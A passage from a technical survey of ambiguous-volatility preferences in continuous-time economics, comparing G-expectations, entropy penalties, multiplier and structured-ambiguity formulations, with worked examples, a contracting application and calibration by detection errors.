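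The condition on jumps in the payoff is necessary. Suppose the stock starts at ½ and the contract pays 2 if the stock ends at exactly 0. With normally distributed steps, the stock has probability zero of ending there, so the discrete price is 0 for every n. In the limiting formula, the opponent can choose the prediction-market martingale, which ends at 0 with probability ½ and has a penalty of 0.77. The expected payoff is then 1, so the formula gives at least 1 − 0.77 = 0.23.

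In *Representation Theorems for Convex Expectations and Semigroups on Path Space*, Criens and Kupper (2025) address whether the limiting preference is consistent over time. They define a convex expectation as a rule that values payoffs after every history, obeys the tower property, meets some continuity conditions, and values a mix of payoffs at no more than the weighted average of their separate values, which is how a seller's price reflects diversification. Every such rule is the highest expected value net of a penalty on models, and every penalty with the right properties defines such a rule. One of these properties replaces rectangularity. If no date has a positive probability of a jump, the penalty on a model must equal the smallest penalty compatible with its behaviour up to a date s, plus the expected penalty on what follows.

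They apply this to controlled diffusions with a running cost. The drift, volatility and cost must be bounded and continuous, and the controls must come from a compact set. The entropy penalty does not qualify, because ν can be any positive number and the cost is unbounded at both ends. Limiting ν to values between, say, 0.1 and 10 solves the problem. Dolinsky and Zhang show that the worst volatility stays within fixed bounds for smooth bounded payoffs with bounded derivatives whose curvature stays below the breakdown point by a fixed margin. For these payoffs, sufficiently wide limits on ν do not change the result.

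Together, the 2025 papers justify the limit for many terminal payoffs under constant benchmark volatility and show that the truncated limiting preference is time-consistent. Criens and Kupper do not start from discrete time. Dolinsky and Zhang do not include discounting, intermediate utility or a benchmark volatility that depends on X, all of which are in Peter Hansen's general formulation.

### A different penalty from trees

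The one-step cost assumed normal steps. On a binomial tree, a change in the size of the steps takes X to points that the benchmark never reaches, so relative entropy is infinite after a single step. A trinomial tree avoids this. X moves up or down by σ̄√Δ or stays where it is, and the opponent raises volatility by making moves more likely. Backhoff and Zhang (2026), in *Reciprocal Specific Relative Entropy Between Continuous Martingales*, take the rescaled limit as σ̄ becomes large. Up to a constant factor they obtain

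½ E^Q ∫₀¹ (Σ log Σ + 1 − Σ) dt

They call this the reciprocal specific relative entropy. For a diffusion whose volatility depends only on its position, this entropy equals the specific relative entropy with Q and Brownian motion swapped, but only if the quadratic variation of Q over the year is certain to be 1.

| Variance relative to benchmark | Specific relative entropy | Reciprocal version |
|---|---|---|
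| 0 | infinite | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.318 | 0.202 |
| 1.44 | 0.038 | 0.043 |
| 4 | 0.807 | 1.273 |

Backhoff and Zhang use the new quantity to choose among models of prediction markets, and find that the Wright–Fisher diffusion, a standard model of gene frequencies, minimises it. Using it as a penalty in a preference would avoid a breakdown point, because the worst case, ν² = exp(−σ²V″/θ), is finite for every V″. With σ = 0.2 and θ = 0.1, the seller of X(1)² would ask 0.061 instead of 0.081. It would also rule out last-instant explosions, because the penalty for producing a given variance grows without limit as the time available shrinks. The choice of discrete model therefore affects the limit here, as it did for the chained semideviation.

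### A firm with an unobserved manager

Peter Hansen applies the preference to a firm with outside investors. If the manager works, cash arrives at a mean rate μ with volatility σ. The manager can instead slack, gaining λ (between 0 and 1) for each unit of expected cash lost. The investors see the cash but not the effort. Everyone is risk-neutral, and the manager discounts at a rate γ above the interest rate r.

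The investors track W, the value of the future pay they have promised the manager. Working is worthwhile for the manager only if W changes by at least λ for each unit by which cash is above or below its mean. If W falls to zero, the investors liquidate the firm for L, which is less than the firm's value as a going concern. If W reaches an upper boundary W̄, they start paying the manager.

The threat of liquidation makes the investors' value F(W) concave, so they dislike volatility even though they are risk-neutral. If they could observe effort, W would not have to respond to cash flows at all and ambiguity about volatility would cost them nothing. With the entropy penalty, the worst case is

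ν² = θ/(θ + λ²σ²F″)

In his numerical example μ = 10, σ = 5, λ = 0.2, r = 0.1, γ = 0.15, L = 90 and θ = 5. At W = 0 the equation for F reduces to log ν² = 2(μ − rL)/θ = 0.4, which gives a worst-case volatility of 6.1. At W̄, where F″ is zero, the worst case is the benchmark value of 5. In a version of the contract that neither side would want to renegotiate, the worst-case volatility falls steadily as W rises. (The proposition states the opposite, but its proof and the surrounding text give this direction.)

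Under the G-expectation, the worst-case volatility is σ̄ whatever the state of the firm, and the best contract is the one both sides would sign if they believed the volatility was σ̄.

The firm can implement the contract with ordinary securities: equity, of which the manager owns a share λ, long-term debt and a credit line. The credit limit is W̄/λ and the yearly coupon on the debt is μ − γW̄/λ. (The paper gives the limit as W̄/γ, which does not fit its own coupon formula.) More ambiguity raises W̄ under either formulation, because investors who fear volatility want a larger buffer before liquidation. In the example, each unit increase in W̄ raises the credit limit by 5 and lowers the coupon by 0.75. The firm therefore relies more on its credit line and less on long-term debt, while the manager's share stays the same.

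The contract stays the same if the manager is ambiguity-averse too. Its value to the manager is exactly W, and because this is linear in W, the opponent cannot lower it by distorting volatility. The manager therefore acts as if the benchmark were true, while the investors act as if cash flows were more volatile, so the manager looks overconfident to them. This result assumes that contracts cannot refer to realised volatility. Otherwise the manager could insure the investors against it at no cost to either side.

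If the investors also price the firm's shares, and S(W) is the share price, the expected return in excess of the interest rate is

−½λ²σ²(ν² − 1) S″/S

The premium is zero without ambiguity and positive in the numerical results. The premium and the yield spread on the firm's debt are generally higher when the firm is close to default. As W approaches W̄, ν² approaches 1 and the premium disappears. With a fixed range of volatilities, the factor ν² − 1 would be the same at every W.

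Peter Hansen cites as evidence the fact that credit lines make up more than a quarter of the debt of listed companies and a larger share for smaller firms, whose cash flows may be more ambiguous. This evidence is weak because smaller firms also find it harder to issue bonds.

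## Choosing a formulation for uncertainty that varies over time

Suppose the payoff at date T is −½cX(T)², with c = 10. This is a loss that grows with the distance of X(T) from zero, like a penalty for missing a target. In the benchmark, X starts at 0, has no drift and has a variance of σ² = 0.04 a year. The payoff has an explicit value under each of the main formulations.

### One payoff, four values

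Under the benchmark, X(T)² has mean 0.04T, so the payoff is worth −5 × 0.04T = −0.2T.

The payoff is concave, so under the G-expectation the worst case is the highest volatility. With σ̄² = 0.05, the value is −0.25T.

With the entropy penalty on volatility and θ = 2, the value function's second derivative is −10 at every date. The worst case multiplies the variance by 2/(2 − 0.4) = 1.25, which again raises it to 0.05. The expected loss is therefore 0.25 a year, but the penalty term adds back 1.25 − 1 − log 1.25, or about 0.027 a year. The net value is T log 0.8, or about −0.223T.

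The multiplier preference with θ = 2 gives −2 log E[exp(2.5X(T)²)]. For a standard normal W, E[exp(sW²)] = (1 − 2s)^(−1/2) when s < ½. Here s = 0.1T, so the value is log(1 − 0.2T).

| Formulation | Formula | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | −0.2T | −0.200 | −0.400 | −0.800 |
| G-expectation, σ̄² = 0.05 | −0.25T | −0.250 | −0.500 | −1.000 |
| Volatility penalty, θ = 2 | T log 0.8 | −0.223 | −0.446 | −0.893 |
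| Multiplier, θ = 2 | log(1 − 0.2T) | −0.223 | −0.511 | −1.609 |

The last two rows agree at T = 1 only because of the choice of units. In the multiplier preference, θ is measured in utility per unit of relative entropy. In the volatility penalty, it is measured in utility per year, because the penalty builds up with time. Measuring time in months would change the penalty's θ from 2 to 1/6 but leave the multiplier's θ at 2. For this payoff, the two values agree when the penalty's θ times the horizon equals the multiplier's θ. If the multiplier's θ were 4, they would agree at T = 2 instead.

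At T = 1, both worst-case models make X(1) normal with variance 0.05. The volatility penalty does this by raising the variance throughout the year. The multiplier preference leaves volatility at 0.2 and adds a drift that pushes X away from zero at a yearly rate of 0.2X/(1 − 0.2s), where s is the number of years left. This drift compounds over longer horizons. Under the multiplier preference, the worst-case variance of X(4) at T = 4 is 0.8, five times the benchmark figure, and the value at T = 5 is minus infinity.

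The multiplier value breaks down when c × T reaches θ/σ² = 50, so doubling the position is equivalent to doubling the horizon. The volatility penalty breaks down when c reaches 50, whatever the horizon, and the G-expectation never breaks down.

A second payoff, −5 times the quadratic variation of X, distinguishes the two preferences at T = 1. Its benchmark value is also −0.2T, and the G-expectation and the volatility penalty value it the same as the first payoff. The multiplier preference again makes no deduction for it. The multiplier preference is therefore unsuitable for someone who worries that next year will be volatile, even if it gives a plausible value for one payoff.

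### Does observing volatility remove the doubt?

In *New Formulations of Ambiguous Volatility with an Application to Optimal Dynamic Contracting*, Peter Hansen gives three reasons why a finite θ for the volatility penalty can be reasonable, even though quadratic variation reveals volatility in continuous time. First, researchers have proposed many models of changing volatility and agree on none of them. Second, many quantities, such as accounting figures, inflation and the values of illiquid assets, are observed infrequently, so a diffusion is only a convenient approximation. Third, even frequently recorded prices contain errors from trading frictions.

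A numerical example supports the second reply. With n observations, the standard error of an estimated variance is √(2/n) times the variance. For an estimate of 0.04, ten years of quarterly data give a standard error of 0.009, so a true variance of 0.05 is barely more than one standard error away. One year of daily data gives a standard error of 0.0036.

Measurement noise is a weaker defence. Suppose each recorded log price has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.0005. This adds 0.0000005 on average to each squared change. With five-minute data there are about 19,700 changes in a trading year, so the estimated variance rises from 0.04 to almost 0.05. With daily data it rises only to 0.0401. An observer can therefore avoid most of the bias by sampling less often, or correct for it with existing estimators.

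*Ambiguous volatility and asset pricing in continuous time* distinguishes uncertainty about past volatility from uncertainty about future volatility, which can remain even when the past is known perfectly. If the only two hypotheses were a constant volatility of 0.15 and a constant volatility of 0.25, a short stretch of data would settle which was right, because under each hypothesis future volatility equals past volatility. Epstein and Ji consider someone who thinks that poorly understood factors can change volatility at any time. This person can measure last month's volatility exactly and still not know next month's.

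When data are frequent, doubt about a constant but unknown volatility is hard to justify, and the decision maker should estimate it. Doubt about a volatility that may change is reasonable, but it does not by itself justify a fixed range. Market volatility tends to persist, so after a calm week a calm day is more likely than a turbulent one. A fixed range of 0.15 to 0.25 does not reflect this persistence. A history-dependent range that is narrow around recent volatility for the next day and wider for next year would be easier to defend.

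Another option is to treat volatility as a state variable that follows its own diffusion, with an ambiguous drift and a known volatility of volatility. All the models then agree on which events are impossible, so the methods for ambiguous drift apply. Epstein and Ji object that the decision maker must now trust a model of the volatility of volatility, and they doubt that people usually have better evidence about that than about volatility itself.

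### Calibrating doubt with detection errors

Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, propose a way to judge θ. An observer gives the benchmark and the worst-case model equal prior probability, sees N years of data, and picks the more likely model. Let L be the likelihood ratio of the worst-case model to the benchmark. The average probability of picking the wrong model is

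½ E^P[min(L, 1)]

If L is above 1, the observer picks the worst-case model, which is an error if the benchmark is true. If L is below 1, the observer picks the benchmark, which is an error if the worst-case model is true. Multiplying the benchmark's probabilities by L gives the worst-case model's probabilities.

The exact error is often hard to compute, so Anderson and colleagues bound it using the inequality min(L, 1) ≤ L^a, which holds for any a between 0 and 1. For a diffusion whose drift changes by a constant σh, a = ½ gives the tightest bound, ½ exp(−h²N/8). This bound can be loose. With h = 0.1 and a century of data, it is 44 per cent, compared with the actual error rate of 31 per cent given earlier.

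To calibrate θ, one picks a value, solves the decision problem, finds the worst-case model and computes the error rate. If the observer would rarely be wrong, the decision maker is guarding against a model that data would soon reject, and θ should be higher. In the running example, with the multiplier's worst case, an observer of the whole path would be wrong 47 per cent of the time at T = 1 and 32 per cent of the time at T = 4. The large loss in the last column of the first table therefore comes from a model that is fairly hard to reject within four years.

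When two models have different volatilities, the answer depends on how often the observer looks. The table compares two pairs of models over one year. Both models in the first pair have a volatility of 0.2, and both in the second have no drift.

| Observations in the year | Error rate, drift 0 or 0.02 | Error rate, variance 0.04 or 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 per cent | 47 per cent |
| 12 | 48 per cent | 39 per cent |
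| 252 | 48 per cent | 11 per cent |
| 19,656 (five-minute data) | 48 per cent | practically zero |

Anderson and colleagues trace this to the contribution of a single observation. In the bound, each observation multiplies the error by the expected value of L^a for that step. If only the drifts differ, this factor tends to 1 as the step shrinks, and the product over a year has a positive limit. If the variances are 0.04 and 0.05, the factor with a = ½ is 0.997 however short the step, so the product goes to zero as the number of observations grows. They therefore consider only alternatives with the benchmark's volatility, although they note that real data are discrete and never reveal volatility exactly.

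Peter Hansen's solution is either to fix the observation interval Δ for the calibration or to add measurement error. An observer would confuse variances of 0.04 and 0.05 about 19 per cent of the time with ten years of monthly data, but less than 0.01 per cent of the time with ten years of daily data. The volatility penalty with θ = 2, whose worst case here is 0.05, therefore looks reasonable with monthly data and far too cautious with daily data, so a calibrated θ means little unless Δ is also reported.

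Measurement error helps only if it keeps hiding volatility as observations become more frequent. Independent errors in individual prices average out, so they only delay the observer in learning the volatility. If the observer instead sees X only through a running signal with its own Brownian noise, the signal's quadratic variation comes entirely from that noise, so the error rate stays positive in continuous time.

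### Setting bounds before solving the problem

The worst-case model depends on the payoff, so this procedure can produce a different θ for every decision. Balter and Pelsser (2015), in *Quantifying Ambiguity Bounds Through Hypothetical Statistical Testing*, reverse the order by starting with a hypothetical test of the benchmark at a future date T, with a probability of, say, 5 per cent of wrongly rejecting it. Any alternative that the test would detect with a probability below, say, 80 per cent belongs to the decision maker's set. The horizon T is the period over which the decision maker expects no structural break, so a longer horizon means less ambiguity.

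For a constant change of drift σh, the rule allows h up to about 2.49/√T. With T = 25 and σ = 0.2, the yearly drift can differ from the benchmark by up to ten percentage points. The value κ = 0.1 from the earlier portfolio examples would correspond to a stable period of more than 600 years, so by this standard it represents very mild doubt. Balter and Pelsser also treat drifts that vary randomly over time, and their bound does not depend on the decision problem.

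They consider only changes of drift, but the same test can give a range for volatility if one fixes the observation interval. With a benchmark variance of 0.04 and a stable period of one year, the highest variance in the set is 0.108 for monthly data, 0.050 for daily data and 0.041 for five-minute data. A person with daily data and one stable year could therefore defend the σ̄² of 0.05 in the running example.

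### Parameters that change in unknown ways

Many decision makers have a few specific models in mind and suspect that all of them are wrong. Hansen and Sargent (2020), in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, separate doubt about which of these models to use from doubt that any of them is correct. The decision maker has a reason for choosing each structured model, which has a small number of parameters. The unstructured models are all the others that would be hard to distinguish from a structured model using data.

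If the parameters are fixed for all time, a set of priors over the structured models is generally not rectangular, because the beliefs after every history must come from the same initial prior. The set becomes rectangular if the parameters can change at any moment within given limits and the decision maker assigns no probabilities to those changes. Rectangularity then reflects the models the decision maker considers possible, and is not just a technical convenience.

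Hansen and Sargent (2019), in *Macroeconomic Uncertainty Prices when Beliefs are Tenuous*, apply this to an investor who does not know how long changes in economic growth will persist. The investor fears that weak growth will last and that strong growth will soon fade. Both fears can arise together only if the degree of persistence changes over time. The price of uncertainty therefore varies with the state of the economy, even though the investor's preferences stay the same.

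The simplest limit on such models, κ-ignorance, is a constant cap on the drift distortion at every instant. It does not suit this example, because an error in the persistence parameter causes a larger error in drift the further growth is from its mean. Hansen and Sargent instead cap the rate at which relative entropy builds up, with an adjustment for the current state.

### Why an entropy neighbourhood cannot be made rectangular

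To allow for unstructured models, one might add every model whose total relative entropy with respect to a structured model is within some bound. The resulting set is not rectangular, and neither is the set defined by the cap on total entropy discussed earlier. Hansen and Sargent show that adding the combinations needed to make it rectangular brings in practically every model.

Suppose the allowance for one year is 0.005, enough for a constant h of 0.1. An opponent could instead set h = 10 for a ten-thousandth of a year, or about 53 minutes, and h = 0 for the rest. With σ = 0.2, the drift during this burst is 2 a year. The same burst could occur in any other 53 minutes of the year, and each of these models is in the neighbourhood. A rectangular set must therefore also contain the model that joins all the bursts, which has a drift of 2 all year and a relative entropy of 50, ten thousand times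 the allowance. Shorter bursts allow drifts of any size, positive or negative, so the lowest expected value of X(1) over the enlarged set is minus infinity.

Their two-period version shows the problem without continuous time. Suppose the total allowance is 0.05 and the decision maker learns at date 1 whether some event has happened. If the benchmark probability of the event is below 1 − exp(−0.05), or about 4.9 per cent, the enlarged set places no limit on beliefs after the event. The opponent can make the event almost impossible using only part of the allowance. The rest is enough for any distortion after the event, because relative entropy weights that distortion by the event's now tiny probability. If the news at date 1 is a continuous variable, such as a return, each outcome has probability zero, and Hansen and Sargent expect the same conclusion to hold.

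### Dynamic consistency and admissibility

Even a modest enlargement can lead to inadmissible choices. A decision is inadmissible if some alternative does at least as well under every model the decision maker considers possible and strictly better under at least one. The earlier bet on two matching balls from Urn I is worth at least 0.5 for every composition, but the recursion values it at 0.4, so a decision maker who follows the recursion would prefer a sure payment of 0.45. That choice is inadmissible because the payment is worth less than the bet under every composition.

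The maxmin rule over the original set avoids this. If the order of maximising and minimising can be exchanged, the chosen plan is also the best plan for an ordinary Bayesian with the worst-case prior. The decision maker can then ask whether this prior is reasonable, a check the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1952. But these preferences are generally not dynamically consistent, and if the set is enlarged to make them so, the worst-case model may be one that the decision maker never believed in.

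Hansen and Sargent resolve the conflict by using a bound for one doubt and a penalty for the other. The structured models form a rectangular set. An unstructured model incurs a penalty of θ times its discounted relative entropy to the nearest structured model, so no set of unstructured models needs enlarging. With Z the volatility of the continuation value, the ambiguity term per unit of time is

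min { sZ : s ∈ Ξ } − Z²/(2θ)

where Ξ is the current set of structured drift distortions. (Their own notation splits θ into a penalty parameter and the discount rate.) If Ξ runs from −κ to κ, the term is −κ|Z| − Z²/(2θ), the sum of the deductions under κ-ignorance and under the multiplier preference. For λ units of X(1), with σ = 0.2, κ = 0.1 and θ = 1, the deduction is 0.02λ + 0.02λ². Doubt about the structured models matters most for small positions, and fear that all of them are wrong matters most for large ones.

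The resulting preferences are dynamically consistent, and the decision maker can apply Good's check to the worst structured model, but this secures only a weaker form of admissibility than the ordinary one. The penalty term lowers the value of a risky plan under every structured model, so the decision maker may turn down a bet that has positive expected utility under all of them. Hansen and Sargent would reply that this caution is intended, because the decision maker distrusts every structured model, but someone who rejects the choice of 0.45 in the urn example may be uncomfortable with that reply.

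Calibration also has two parts: comparing the worst-case model with the benchmark, and comparing it with the nearest structured model. In their slides *Millions and Billions of Martingales*, Hansen and Sargent (2019) measure how long the bound on detection errors takes to halve in each comparison. In their most pessimistic case, it takes 60 periods against the benchmark and 142 against the nearest structured model. With a milder fear of misspecification, it takes 198 and 668 periods, respectively.

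### From the doubt to the formulation

How much learning matters depends on whether the decision maker doubts the drift or the variance. An observer would need about 650 years of data to distinguish two drifts that differ by 0.02 with an error rate of 10 per cent. Anderson and colleagues use this slowness to justify a decision maker who accepts misspecification as permanent, because someone who discounts the future gains little from waiting to learn. Their argument fails for doubts about a constant variance, because a year of daily data is enough to tell a variance of 0.04 from one of 0.05 with nearly the same error rate.

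Where learning does matter, the penalty can depend on the data. *Pathwise Stochastic Control with Applications to Robust Filtering* (2019) penalizes a set of parameters by the negative logarithm of their posterior density, which combines prior beliefs with the likelihood of the observations so far. For a constant drift, the likelihood part of such a penalty is t(μ̂ − μ)²/(2σ²) after t years, where μ̂ is the estimate. With σ = 0.2, the penalty on a drift four percentage points from the estimate is 0.5 after 25 years and 2 after a century. A penalty of this kind on volatility again requires a fixed observation interval. If the estimated variance is 0.04, the penalty on a variance of 0.05 is 0.14 after a year of monthly data and 2.9 after a year of daily data, and it goes to infinity as the interval shrinks.

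The choice between a bound and a penalty depends on what the decision maker can justify. A bound needs a specific limit, such as the lowest and highest figures from rival models or the result of a hypothetical test. If the limit is arbitrary, so is the value. In the running example, raising σ̄² from 0.05 to 0.06 lowers the G-expectation from −0.25 to −0.30 a year. A penalty suits someone who trusts the benchmark more than nearby models and cannot say where the plausible models end. Halving θ from 2 to 1 lowers the value under the volatility penalty only from −0.223 to −0.255 a year, but at θ = 0.5 it is −0.402, and at 0.4 it is minus infinity. Anyone who uses a penalty should therefore check how far the payoff is from the breakdown point, and for the multiplier preference this check has to include the horizon.

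| What is in doubt | Does learning matter? | What can be defended | Formulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift that may change at any time | Little | A bound from rival models or a hypothetical test | κ-ignorance, or a g-expectation with another drift set |
| Drift, with one trusted benchmark and no list of alternatives | Little, because data accumulate slowly | A penalty, calibrated by detection errors | Multiplier preference |
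| A constant drift or a hidden state | Yes | A prior, and a coefficient of ambiguity aversion per year | Smooth preference with the scaled coefficient |
| Parameters that vary in unknown ways, in models that may all be wrong | Only through the current state | Bounds on the parameters and a penalty for other errors | Structured ambiguity |
| A constant volatility, frequent data | Yes, and it soon ends the doubt | Neither is needed | Estimate it and use the ordinary model |
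| A constant volatility, infrequent data | Yes | A likelihood-based penalty at a fixed Δ | Discrete-time model with that Δ |
| Future volatility, no trusted benchmark | Only if the range depends on history | A range | G-expectation, or Epstein and Ji's extension of it |
| Future volatility, with a trusted benchmark | Only through the benchmark | A penalty, calibrated at a stated Δ | Entropy penalty on volatility |
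| Both drift and future volatility | Differs between the two | A separate bound for each | Epstein and Ji's joint set of drifts and volatilities |
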